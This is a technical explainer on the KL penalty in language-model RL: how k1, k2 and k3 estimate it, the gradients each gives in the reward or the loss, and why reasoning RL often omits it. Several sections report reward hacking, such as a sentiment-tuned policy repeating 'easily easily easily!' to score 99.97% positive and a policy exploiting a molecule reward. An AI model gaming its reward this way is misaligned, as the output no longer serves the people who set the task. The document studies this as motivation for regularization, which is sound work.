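# The KL penalty in practice: how it is estimated, what gradients it produces, and why reasoning RL often drops it

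## What the KL penalty is and where it enters training

Developers usually train a language model to predict text first and apply reinforcement learning (RL) later. In RL, the model writes responses to prompts, a scoring rule gives each response a number, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The KL penalty is a term that lowers the RL training objective as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before RL began. "KL" stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

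The KL penalty is a short formula, but implementing it requires several decisions, because summing over every possible response is infeasible and the penalty can enter the update at more than one place.

### The policy and its update

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the sampling program draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole response y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

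π(y|x) = ∏ₜ π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

In the vocabulary of RL this distribution over responses is the policy, written π. The reward R(x, y) is the score of one response, and training aims to raise the average reward over the policy's own responses. Since the random draw has no derivative, the optimizer cannot simply differentiate through it. It uses the policy gradient instead:

∇E[R] = E[(R(x, y) − b) ∇log π(y|x)]

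The factor ∇log π(y|x), the score function, is the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled response more likely. Each sample moves the parameters along its own score function, with a strength and sign that depend on R − b. Here b is a baseline, such as the average reward, and R − b is the advantage, which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes as how much better a response is than the average one. Subtracting the baseline makes the gradient less noisy without changing its expected value. The probabilities of all responses sum to one, so the score function averages to zero over the policy's own samples, and any b that does not depend on the response adds nothing to the expected gradient.

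### Two directions of divergence

For distributions p and q over the same outcomes,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)),

where the sum runs over all outcomes y. The result is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. People speak loosely of a "distance", but swapping the arguments changes the value.

Suppose only two responses exist, A and B. The reference policy π_ref gives each a probability of 0.5, and RL has moved the policy π to 0.99 for A and 0.01 for B. Then the reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), is 0.99 log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.5), or about 0.64 nats, and the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), is about 1.61. If the policy's probability of B falls to zero, the reverse KL rises only to log 2, about 0.69, while the forward KL goes to infinity. So the reverse KL penalizes the policy only modestly for dropping a response that is common under the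 reference. The penalty is much larger when the policy often produces a response that is rare under the reference. If the reference probabilities are 0.99 for A and 0.01 for B, and the policy moves to 0.5 for each, the reverse KL is 1.61, and it grows without limit as the reference probability of B approaches zero.

RL for language models normally uses the reverse KL. It is an average over the policy's own samples, which the training program has already generated. The full objective, as *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) writes it for a study of these penalties, is in essence

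E[R] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

averaged over prompts. The coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty against the reward.

If π could be any distribution at all, the best one would have a closed form:

π∗(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute π∗ into the objective and collect terms. For a single prompt the objective equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π∗). Only the second part depends on π, and it is largest, at zero, when π = π∗. In the two-response example with equal reference probabilities, a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B, and β = 1, the optimum has odds of e to 1, so A gets a probability of about 0.73.

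### Why researchers added it

The penalty is older than large language models. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, trained a small recurrent network on 30,000 songs and then used RL to make its melodies obey rules of music theory. They kept a fixed copy of the original network as a "prior policy" and maximized E[r]/c − KL(q‖p), with q the trained policy and p the prior. Multiplying through by c gives the objective above, with c in the role of β. (Their algorithms were variants of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each next note, and not the policy gradient.)

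They gave three reasons: the policy should retain what it had learned from data, its samples should stay diverse (the reverse KL contains an entropy term that rewards spread), and a hand-written reward should not be trusted completely. Their experiments gave some support to the first and third. A network trained on the music rules alone drifted until the original network gave its notes an average probability of about 0.026, no better than random choice among the 38 available actions. The networks with the prior stayed closer. In a second experiment, on drug-like molecules, the policy could exploit the reward by writing the one-atom string "N" over and over, or long chains of carbon, so the team added further penalties to the reward by hand.

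Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, brought the idea to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and to a learned reward. Human labelers picked the best of four texts, a second network (the reward model) learned to predict their choices, and RL then optimized the policy against that network's score r. The reward that RL actually received was

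R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)),

and its penalty part averages to β KL(π‖π_ref). The stated purposes had shifted a little since the melodies. The penalty still acted as an entropy bonus. It also kept the policy within the range of texts where the reward model's scores were valid, since that model had learned from samples of the original policy. And in the tasks on style it formed part of the task itself: labelers judged only whether a text was happy or vivid, and the team relied on the penalty for coherence and relevance.

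The most quoted demonstration of why the KL penalty matters is still a run without it, which used a sentiment classifier as the reward. The policy answered quite different story openings with the same string of repeated words ("easily easily easily!"), and the classifier rated the output 99.97% positive. The policy had both exploited the reward and lost readable language. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus also produced gibberish, which suggests that the penalty helps by keeping the policy close to a model of real text, and that randomness alone is not enough. These are a handful of printed samples from a deliberately crude reward, so they do not show how often such failures happen.

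A bug in the same project showed the limit of this protection. It flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL term, so training optimized for the texts labelers liked least while still keeping the policy close to natural language. The model produced fluent text that was sexually explicit regardless of the prompt. The KL penalty limits drift from the reference, but it does not correct a reward that favors the wrong kind of fluent text.

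Ziegler and colleagues also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore fixed a target divergence, such as 10 nats for positive sentiment, and used a controller that raised β when the measured divergence was above the target and lowered it when it was below.

InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, made the arrangement standard. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the reference was a model already trained on human demonstrations, rather than the raw pretrained model, and the penalty applied at each token. The paper's only stated reason for the penalty is to "mitigate overoptimization of the reward model"; it no longer cites diversity and coherence. Performance on public language benchmarks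 fell despite the penalty, and the team experimented with mixing ordinary text prediction back into the RL updates to repair it. The models known as InstructGPT include that extra term.

A learned reward model approximates human judgment, and a policy that moves far enough from the reference model will produce texts on which the approximation is poor. Training for mathematics and code often uses a verifiable reward instead, computed by a rule or a checker. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, for example, a program extracts the final answer from a marked box in the response and returns 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 if not. This comparison remains valid however far the policy moves. There is therefore much less need for a KL penalty to keep the policy where the reward is reliable, though the arguments for using one to preserve diversity and retained knowledge still apply. Some reasoning recipes,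 including *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), omit the penalty "to encourage exploration".

### PPO, GRPO and the place of the penalty

Generating responses is expensive, so training programs like to take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind both GPT-2 fine-tuning and InstructGPT, handles this with the importance ratio ρ = π/π_old: the current probability of a token divided by its probability under the old policy, the one that generated the batch. For each token with advantage A, PPO maximizes

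min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where the clip function cuts ρ off at the ends of the interval.

Suppose ε = 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.10 when the program sampled it. If its advantage is positive, the gradient raises its probability until it reaches 0.12. Above that, the expression is flat, so the token contributes no gradient. A token with negative advantage stops contributing once its probability falls below 0.08. Clipping "removes the incentive" to leave the interval (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017), but a token can still overshoot because other tokens share the same parameters. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the effect as an approximate trust region, a zone around the old policy within which an update is safe, without the second-order computations that an earlier algorithm needed to enforce one.

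PPO estimates advantages with a value network, a further large model that predicts the reward still to come at each token. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without that network. It samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and compares them with each other:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁ … R_G)) / std(R₁ … R_G)

Every token of response i receives the same advantage Aᵢ. With eight responses, two of them correct, and rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) states GRPO in this form, with binary rewards from a verifier and a KL term. If all eight responses are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and any gradient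 from the prompt comes only from the KL term. The original algorithm scored responses with learned reward models, so the older worry about overoptimization still applied when the KL penalty was included in GRPO.

PPO-style RL from human feedback and GRPO both use a penalty written β KL(π‖π_ref), but the former puts it in the reward and the latter puts it in the loss. In the PPO style, the program computes log(π/π_ref) for each sampled token, treats the result as a fixed number, and subtracts β times that number from the token's reward. The penalty then affects the policy gradient only through the advantage, which multiplies the score function. In GRPO, the advantage contains only the task reward, and the loss includes a separate KL estimate alongside the clipped term, so automatic differentiation acts on the estimate directly. *DeepSeekMath* also replaced the plain log-ratio, known as k1,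 with π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1, which is known as k3 and is never negative.

GRPO adds the KL penalty to the loss, so the penalty is not divided by the group's standard deviation. If DeepSeek had put it in the reward, that division would have rescaled it by a different amount for each prompt, and the effective strength of β would have varied. Even if the written formulas are equal, the two placements may not push the parameters in the same direction.

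### Three gaps that share a name

In papers and training logs, "the KL" can refer to any of three different comparisons. The penalty uses the one between the policy and the reference policy. The gap between these two can grow over a whole run, and β controls how strongly the objective penalizes it.

Clipping concerns the gap between the policy and the old policy, which starts at zero with every fresh batch because the program has just copied the current policy into the old one. Small changes can therefore add up across batches. A token whose probability rises by a factor of 1.2 in each of twenty batches never leaves the clipping interval, yet its probability goes from 0.01 to about 0.38. A policy can thus stay near its old policy throughout training and still end far from its reference. The pseudocode in *DeepSeekMath* replaces the old policy with the current policy at every step, but replaces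 the reference only at the start of each outer iteration.

The remaining gap arises because large training systems generate responses with a fast inference engine and compute gradients with separate training code. Lambert points out that in asynchronous systems the two may hold different weights, because updates take time to reach the engine. Even with identical weights, differences in numerical precision or in the order of operations can produce slightly different probabilities for the same token. The responses then come from a distribution that is not exactly the π_old used in the training code's ratios. Raising β does not close this gap, because the gap does not involve the reference policy.

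A figure such as "KL = 10" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which two distributions it compares, in which direction, and over how much text. For example, Ziegler and colleagues set a 10-nat target for positive sentiment over whole continuations of 24 tokens, or about 0.4 nats per token.

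## Estimating the divergence from sampled responses

No training program can sum the reverse KL over every response the policy could give. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, according to *KL for a KL* (2026), which allows roughly 6 × 10⁵¹ different ten-token responses. Real responses have no fixed length, so the full sum has infinitely many terms. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) see no reason to expect an efficient algorithm for computing it when the models are neural networks. The KL value in a training log is therefore an estimate that the program computes from the responses it sampled.

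### The exact sum at a single token

A sum over the next token is a different matter. The network produces a raw score, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary before the program draws one, so all the probabilities at that position are available. The divergence over whole responses also breaks down into these smaller ones. As Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, write it,

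KL(π‖π_ref) = E[Σₜ KL(π(·|y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ π_ref(·|y₁ … yₜ₋₁))],

where the average runs over responses from the policy. (The prompt x is left out here to keep the formula short.) A program could sample a response and then, at each position, add up the divergence over all 150,000 possible next tokens.

Memory is the obstacle to computing the KL exactly at each token. *OPRD* (2026) compares the memory use of the two approaches for on-policy distillation, where a student model learns to match a teacher on the student's own responses. The loss is the same reverse KL, with the teacher as the reference. For B responses of T tokens, an estimate from the sampled tokens needs memory proportional to BT, while the exact per-token sum needs memory proportional to BT|V|, where |V| is the vocabulary size. A single response of 8,000 tokens with Qwen3's vocabulary gives 1.2 billion logits per model, or 2.4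 GB at two bytes each. Ordinary text-prediction training has the same problem. *Cut Your Losses in Large-Vocabulary Language Models* (Wijmans, Huval and colleagues, 2024) cut the memory for computing the loss of Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 from 24 GB to 1 MB by never storing the full set of logits.

Similar code now exists for the KL. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) describes a GPU routine that computes the exact per-token KL by processing the vocabulary in tiles, keeping running totals and discarding each tile after use. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also computes the exact KL, but it stores only the teacher's final hidden state at each position and rebuilds the logits from it when training needs them. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) proposes an estimator that sums exactly over the k most likely tokens, draws one token from the rest, and multiplies that token's log-ratio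 by the total probability of the rest. The estimate stays unbiased, and memory grows with k instead of |V|.

The exact per-token sum is computationally demanding but feasible for a team that writes the code for it. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that estimating from the sampled token alone is still standard practice. This estimate needs only the token's log-probabilities under the policy and the reference.

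### k1, k2 and k3

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a short blog post, compared three ways of turning those two numbers into an estimate. Let y be a sample from the policy and let r = π_ref(y)/π(y). (This r is a ratio of probabilities and has nothing to do with the reward.)

In the earlier two-response world, suppose a policy gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, and a reference gives each 0.5. The true reverse KL is 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5), or 0.193. The ratio r is 0.625 for A and 2.5 for B.

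The simplest estimator is k1 = −log r, the log-ratio from PPO-style training. It is unbiased because its average is the KL. But its value is 0.470 when the program draws A and −0.916 when it draws B, so one draw in five gives a negative estimate, even though the KL cannot be negative. This happens whenever the policy samples something to which the reference assigns a higher probability than the policy does. The average is correct only because these negative values offset the positive ones. *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (2026) gives the variance for one token as Σ π (log(π/π_ref))² − KL². In this example, the standard deviation is 0.55, almost three times the true KL.

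Schulman's second estimator, k2 = ½(log r)², treats any gap between the two models as distance, whatever its sign. It is never negative, and its standard deviation in the example is only 0.12. Its average is 0.172, about 11% too low. To see why the bias is small when the models are close, write r = 1 + u. The average of r over the policy's samples is Σ π · (π_ref/π) = Σ π_ref = 1, so u averages to zero. Expanding both estimators in powers of u gives

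k1 = −u + u²/2 − u³/3 + …
k2 = u²/2 − u³/2 + …

The first-order term of k1 vanishes in the average, and what remains agrees with k2 up to second order. Schulman makes the same argument in terms of f-divergences, a family of distance measures that all look alike when the two distributions nearly coincide. (The label is a little loose for k2, because ½(log r)² stops being convex once r exceeds e, but the argument only needs values of r near 1.)

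The expansion also suggests how to repair k1. Most of its noise when r is near 1 comes from the term −u, which averages to zero and so carries no information about the KL. Statisticians remove such noise with a control variate, a quantity of known mean that moves with or against the estimate. Schulman added a multiple of r − 1:

−log r + λ(r − 1)

The estimator −log r + λ(r − 1) is unbiased for any λ, because r − 1 has mean zero. When r is large, −log r is low and r − 1 is high, so the two partly cancel. Setting λ = 1 gives k3 = r − 1 − log r. Because log r is concave, it lies below its tangent line r − 1 everywhere except at r = 1, where they touch. The gap between them is k3, so k3 cannot be negative on any sample.

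| Estimator | Value on A | Value on B | Mean (true KL 0.193) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 = −log r | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.55 |
| k2 = ½(log r)² | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.12 |
| k3 = r − 1 − log r | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.20 |

Schulman chose λ = 1 for convenience. Amini and colleagues prove that the covariance of k1 and r − 1 is −(KL(π‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π)), so the λ that minimizes the variance is the sum of those two divergences divided by the variance of r. In the example this is 0.416/0.5625, or about 0.74, and the estimate is then exactly 0.193 for both A and B. Such an exact result is possible only when there are two outcomes. The formula for the best λ also contains the KL being estimated, which isn't known in advance.

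Whether k2 or k3 is more accurate depends on the number of samples, because averaging reduces noise but not bias. In the example, k2 has a smaller mean squared error than k3 up to 54 samples and a larger one after that. Beyond about 700 samples, even k1 has a smaller error than k2. Tang and Munos saw this pattern in a simulation on a small discrete distribution. With few samples, k2 was more accurate than k1, but its error then leveled off because of its bias, while k3 was generally more accurate than k1.

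Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions with equal variance. When the true KL was 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for both k2 and k3, and the bias of k2 was 0.2%. When the distributions were further apart, with a true KL of 0.5, the standard deviations of k1, k2 and k3 were 2, 1.73 and 1.7 times the true value, and the bias of k2 was 25%. k3's advantage over k1 therefore shrank as the distributions separated. Schulman concluded that k3 "appears to be a strictly better estimator" than k2.

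### Where k3 fails

With λ = 1, the covariance result gives the variance of k3 in full:

Var(k3) = Var(k1) + χ²(π_ref‖π) − 2[KL(π‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π)]

The new term is the chi-square divergence, χ²(π_ref‖π) = Σ π_ref²/π − 1, which is the variance of r. So k3 is less noisy than k1 only when the chi-square divergence is less than twice the sum of the two KLs. In the running example, the divergence is 0.56, below the threshold of 0.83. But because π is in the denominator, the divergence becomes very large when the policy gives very little probability to an outcome that is likely under the reference.

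Suppose training moves the policy on to 0.99 for A and 0.01 for B, where the true KL, as before, is 0.64. The standard deviation is 0.46 for k1 and 4.5 for k3. The value of k3 is 0.19 on A and 45 on the rare B. More than a third of batches of 100 samples contain no B, and k3 then averages 0.19, less than a third of the true KL. In a batch with two B's, it averages 1.09. The corresponding averages for k1 are 0.68 with no B and 0.59 with two. The mean of k2 has dropped to 0.31, less than half the true KL. As the policy's probability of B approaches zero, the variance of k3 grows without limit, although the KL stays bounded.

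Liu and colleagues show the same failure with normal distributions, where the variance of k3 is infinite unless the sampling distribution's variance is more than half the reference's. Schulman's examples always meet that condition because the two distributions have equal variance. Liu and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each of four runs, using a standard normal as the reference. The true KL was 1.134. The k1 averages fell between 1.126 and 1.135. The k3 averages were all too low, at 0.81, 0.68, 0.66 and 0.98, and the measured standard deviation ranged from 1.5 to 27. They attribute the shortfall to sampling error, since the samples lacked the few enormous values that would pull the average up.

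They also give a case in which k3 is biased. If the reference gives probability to outcomes that the policy can never produce, r no longer averages to 1. For a policy spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1 and a reference spread evenly from 0 to 2, the KL is log 2, or 0.69, but k3 averages 0.19. A language model's output probabilities are never exactly zero, so r should in principle still average to 1. The variance is also finite, though sometimes huge, because the vocabulary is finite and the length is capped. In practice, k3 can still be biased if the sampling program cuts off unlikely tokens but the training code scores responses with the uncut probabilities.

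The documentation of PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate* includes a warning about such mismatches. The estimate is unbiased only when the tokens came from the distribution whose log-probabilities the caller passes in. On other tokens the result is still non-negative, but it estimates neither direction of the KL. k1 is more useful to log in this respect, because if it stays clearly negative over a large batch, something is wrong with the samples or the probabilities, whereas k3 returns a plausible positive number either way.

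The variance of k3 also depends on whether it is computed per token or once for the whole response. k1 gives the same total either way, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Suppose a response has 20 independent tokens, each with the original probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 under the policy and 0.5 and 0.5 under the reference. The true KL is 3.85. Summing over the tokens gives a standard deviation of 2.5 for k1 and 0.87 for k3. Computing k3 once from the whole-response ratio gives a standard deviation of 87, because that ratio is the product of the per-token ratios and is more likely to be extreme. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) gives the general formula, in which each token's chi-square term is weighted by the squared ratio of all the tokens before it, and warns that these weights make the total severely unstable. GRPO uses the per-token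 form.

### Averaging out the sampled token

Amini and colleagues reduce the noise of k1 without a control variate. They use Rao-Blackwellization, which replaces part of a random estimate with its exact average, given the rest. At each position of a sampled response, they replace the log-ratio of the sampled token with the exact KL over the whole vocabulary, given the preceding tokens, and then sum over positions. This is the exact per-token sum from the start of this section, applied along sampled responses. They prove that the estimator is unbiased and that its variance is never higher than k1's. It also cannot be negative, since each term is a true divergence.

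On a one-token response, this gives 0.193 every time. On longer responses the estimate still varies, because it depends on which earlier tokens were sampled. In a two-token version of the example, the policy again assigns 0.8 and 0.2 after A, where the reference model assigns 0.5 and 0.5, and the two models agree completely after B. The Rao-Blackwellized estimate is then 0.385 if the first token is A and 0.193 if it is B. Its mean is the true KL of 0.347, and its standard deviation is 0.08, compared with 0.80 for k1.

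The measured gain on real models was smaller. Amini and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 trained on film reviews as the reference and fine-tuned a copy to write positive reviews. They took 512 prompts of two to eight tokens from held-out reviews and sampled 4,000 continuations of each. With one sample per estimate and results aggregated over the prompts, the k1 estimate was 6.76 ± 0.16 and the Rao-Blackwellized estimate was 6.76 ± 0.11. Rao-Blackwellization therefore cut the variance roughly in half, about as much as doubling the number of samples would.

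In the same comparison, k3 gave 6.28 ± 2.54. This poor result came from occasional negative reviews, which had a fairly high probability under the original model but which the fine-tuned model hardly ever wrote. Amini and colleagues attribute the low mean to numerical instability in computing the ratio, though a shortage of rare samples, as in the simulation by Liu and colleagues, would also lower it. Replacing λ = 1 with a value tuned on 1,000 samples raised the k3 estimate to 6.76 ± 0.16, no better than k1. These k3 figures use the ratio for the whole response, so they are poor evidence against the per-token form in GRPO, which the comparison did not include.

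For M responses of N tokens, the extra sums take on the order of MN|V| operations, compared with MN for k1. Generating the responses already takes more operations than these sums, because each logit requires a long dot product, so Amini and colleagues consider the total running time unchanged in order of magnitude. They don't count memory, and a program that keeps all the logits for a later pass still needs the gigabytes described above.

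For a monitoring chart, the Rao-Blackwellized estimator is the best choice where memory allows. Per-token k3 is a good lightweight substitute while the policy stays near the reference, and k1 over a large batch is safer once the policy has moved far away. Schulman mentions using the KL "as a diagnostic" as a reason to store only log-probabilities. This ranking applies to measurement. When the estimate is a term in the loss, the optimizer follows its gradient, which can be wrong on average even if the estimate itself is correct on average.

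## The gradient each estimator produces

An accurate estimate of the KL can give a wrong gradient. The simplest setting where this happens treats a whole response as one action, sampled from the current policy. Treating the response as a sequence of tokens, or sampling it from an older policy, adds complications.

The two-response example needs only one parameter, a logit θ with π(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The policy gives A a probability of 0.8, so its θ is log 4, about 1.39. The reference gives A a probability of 0.5, so its θ is 0. The policy's score function is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for A and −0.8 for B. The signs differ because raising θ makes A more likely and B less likely. The average score over the policy's samples is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.

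Differentiating the exact formula for KL(π‖π_ref) gives 0.8 × 0.2 × log 4, or 0.222. The optimizer subtracts the gradient of a penalty, so a positive value lowers θ and moves the policy back toward the reference. A correct implementation of the penalty should produce a gradient of 0.222 on average.

### Two parts of one gradient

Write k(y) for any estimate computed from a sampled response y. Its average is E[k] = Σ π(y) k(y). The parameters enter this sum twice: in the weight π(y), and in k(y) itself, which contains log π(y). The product rule therefore gives two terms, and because ∇π = π ∇log π, each is again an average over the policy's samples:

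∇E[k] = E[k(y) ∇log π(y)] + E[∇k(y)]

The first term, the sampling part, arises because changing the parameters changes how often each response is sampled. The second, the integrand part, arises because the same change alters the quantity being averaged, which is the estimate k for each response. Tang and Munos call these the score-function derivative and the path-wise derivative. If k is unbiased for all parameter values, the two parts sum to the gradient of the KL, but neither has to equal that gradient alone.

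*A Comedy of Estimators* points out that each placement of the penalty supplies one part of the gradient. An estimate in the reward is a fixed number that multiplies the score function, which gives the sampling part. An estimate in the loss gives only the integrand part, because automatic differentiation starts from responses already drawn. It tracks how the parameters affect the log-probabilities of those responses, and through them the estimate, but not how the parameters affect which responses are drawn.

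A batch of 100 samples shows the effect of this omission. Suppose it contains exactly 80 A's and 20 B's, so the average of k1 equals the true KL, 0.193. Raising θ by 0.1 increases π(A) to about 0.816 and the true KL to 0.215. But the batch still has 80 A's and 20 B's, so recomputing the average of k1 with the new probabilities gives 0.192, and the KL appears flat.

### k1 and k2

The reference probability does not depend on the parameters, so differentiating k1 = log π(y) − log π_ref(y) leaves only ∇log π(y). The integrand part of k1 is thus the bare score function, which averages to zero. The whole gradient of the KL must lie in the sampling part:

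∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) ∇log π(y)]

Putting k1 in the reward produces this gradient. In the example, A has a log-ratio of 0.470 and contributes 0.470 × 0.2 = 0.094, while B has a log-ratio of −0.916 and contributes −0.916 × −0.8 = 0.733. Weighting these contributions by 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.222. Liu and colleagues note that InstructGPT used the log-ratio in this way without a formal justification, which they provide with a proof.

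Moving k1 from the reward to the loss removes the penalty. Each A then contributes 0.2 and each B −0.8, and the average is zero. These numbers don't depend on the reference's probabilities, so a different reference model would produce the same updates. The effect is the same as subtracting β from the reward of every response. This only adds noise, with a standard deviation of 0.4β per sample. Liu and colleagues describe it as the inverse of subtracting a baseline. The mistake is easy to miss because the training log still shows an unbiased KL value.

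k2 in the loss works. By the chain rule, the derivative of ½(log(π/π_ref))² is

∇k2 = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) ∇log π(y),

which matches k1 in the reward on every sample as well as on average. It may seem odd that k2, whose mean in this example is 11% too low, gives an exact gradient. The explanation is that the loss does not produce the gradient of k2's mean. That gradient would be 0.172, made up of an integrand part of 0.222 and a sampling part of about −0.05. Automatic differentiation leaves out the sampling part, and what is left happens to be the gradient of the true KL.

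The equality holds before any baseline is subtracted. When k1 is in the reward, the baseline normally applies to it along with the task reward, but it doesn't apply to k2 in the loss. Tang and Munos suggest subtracting from each log-ratio either the true KL, which they call a near-optimal baseline, or the average log-ratio of the other samples. With only two possible responses, subtracting the true KL raises the standard deviation of the gradient from 0.26 to 0.33, and the best constant to subtract would be −0.64. In their simulation with 100 possible responses, subtracting the average of the other samples made the gradient slightly less noisy.

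### k3

The ratio r = π_ref/π has the derivative −r ∇log π, so

∇k3 = (1 − r) ∇log π(y).

The 1 again averages to zero. In the other term, the policy's probabilities cancel:

−E[r ∇log π(y)] = −Σ π_ref(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇KL(π_ref‖π)

The last step holds because KL(π_ref‖π) depends on the parameters only through −Σ π_ref log π. So using k3 in the loss, as GRPO does, gives the gradient of the forward KL. This is also the gradient of ordinary text-prediction training on responses written by the reference model, but it is obtained by reweighting the policy's own samples. Tang and Munos derive the forward KL result but call KL(π_ref‖π) the "reverse" divergence.

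In the example, A contributes 0.375 × 0.2 = 0.075 and B contributes −1.5 × −0.8 = 1.2, for an average of 0.300. This pulls the policy toward the reference, but about a third more strongly than intended.

All of that pull comes from Schulman's control variate, r − 1. If that term is multiplied by λ, its expected gradient in the loss is λ∇KL(π_ref‖π). Setting λ = −1 would still give an unbiased estimate of the KL, but using that estimate in the loss would drive the policy away from the reference. Tang and Munos therefore call the regularizing effect of k3 "completely incidental".

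Setting λ = 0.74, which made the estimate exactly 0.193 for both A and B, gives 0.74 × 0.300 = 0.222, the true gradient. This works because the sampling part of the gradient is zero when the estimate is the same on every sample, so omitting it changes nothing. It doesn't extend to real models, since no single λ makes the estimate constant over many responses.

k3 in the reward has the opposite fault, because it keeps the sampling part and loses the integrand part. Since k3 = k1 + r − 1, its expected gradient is

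∇KL(π‖π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref‖π),

a result that *A Comedy of Estimators* derives in a form for sequences. In the example this is 0.222 − 0.300 = −0.078, so the optimizer raises θ and moves the policy further from the reference.

This happens because k3 is positive on every sample, with a penalty of 0.095 on A and 0.584 on B. RL therefore steers the policy away from B, which has the larger penalty and which the policy already produces too rarely. k1 is −0.916 on B, and this negative penalty acts as a bonus that brings the policy back toward the reference. Such negative values also make k1 a noisy measurement.

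The push away from the reference also grows with distance. When the policy reaches 0.99 for A, the expected gradient of k3 in the reward is −0.44. In this single-action setting, the updates descend KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π_ref‖π), which falls toward minus infinity as the policy's probability for any response the reference uses approaches zero. The updates can sometimes move the policy toward the reference. If the reference gave A a probability of 0.9, a policy at 0.8 would get a gradient of −0.03 and move up toward 0.9, then continue past it.

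Using k3 in both the reward and the loss restores the part of the gradient that each placement misses on its own, giving 0.300 − 0.078 = 0.222. *A Comedy of Estimators* notes that combining the placements also works for other estimators, as long as the samples come from the current policy. The estimator must also be unbiased. Using k2 in both places gives 0.172, the gradient of k2's biased mean. For k3, the combination is equivalent to using k1 in the reward on every sample, because (r − 1 − log r) + (1 − r) = −log r.

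The table lists the factor that multiplies the score function for each response, the average gradient, and the quantity the optimizer in effect minimizes.

| Estimator and placement | Factor on A | Factor on B | Expected gradient (true value 0.222) | Quantity minimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.222 | KL(π‖π_ref) |
| k1 in the loss | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
| k2 in the reward | 0.110 | 0.420 | −0.049 | E[k2] − KL(π‖π_ref) |
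| k2 in the loss | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.222 | KL(π‖π_ref) |
| k3 in the reward | 0.095 | 0.584 | −0.078 | KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π_ref‖π) |
| k3 in the loss | 0.375 | −1.5 | 0.300 | KL(π_ref‖π) |
| k1 in both | 1.470 | 0.084 | 0.222 | KL(π‖π_ref) |
| k2 in both | 0.580 | −0.496 | 0.172 | E[k2] |
| k3 in both | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.222 | KL(π‖π_ref) |

Liu and colleagues observe that putting any estimate in the loss is equivalent to putting some other fixed factor in the reward. To find the factor for each row, let d = log(π/π_ref) and write the estimate as a function f(d). The score function is multiplied by f(d) when the estimate is in the reward and by the derivative f′(d) when it is in the loss. The correct factor is d plus any constant, since constants average out.

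For the result to hold for any two distributions, an estimate in the reward must therefore be k1, up to a constant. An estimate in the loss must satisfy f′(d) = d plus a constant, so it must be k2, possibly plus a multiple of k1. Tang and Munos suggest that k2 is the only loss with the correct gradient, which is right apart from this harmless k1 term. If the estimate appears in both the reward and the loss, it must satisfy f + f′ = d plus a constant. The solutions are Schulman's estimators k1 + λ(r − 1), again up to a constant.

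### How strongly each version pulls

The correct factor, log(π/π_ref), and the factor from using k3 in the loss, 1 − π_ref/π, are nearly equal when the policy is close to the reference, but the gap between them grows quickly as the policy moves away.

| π/π_ref | log(π/π_ref) | 1 − π_ref/π |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 1.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 0.9 | −0.105 | −0.111 |
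| 0.1 | −2.30 | −9 |
| 0.001 | −6.91 | −999 |

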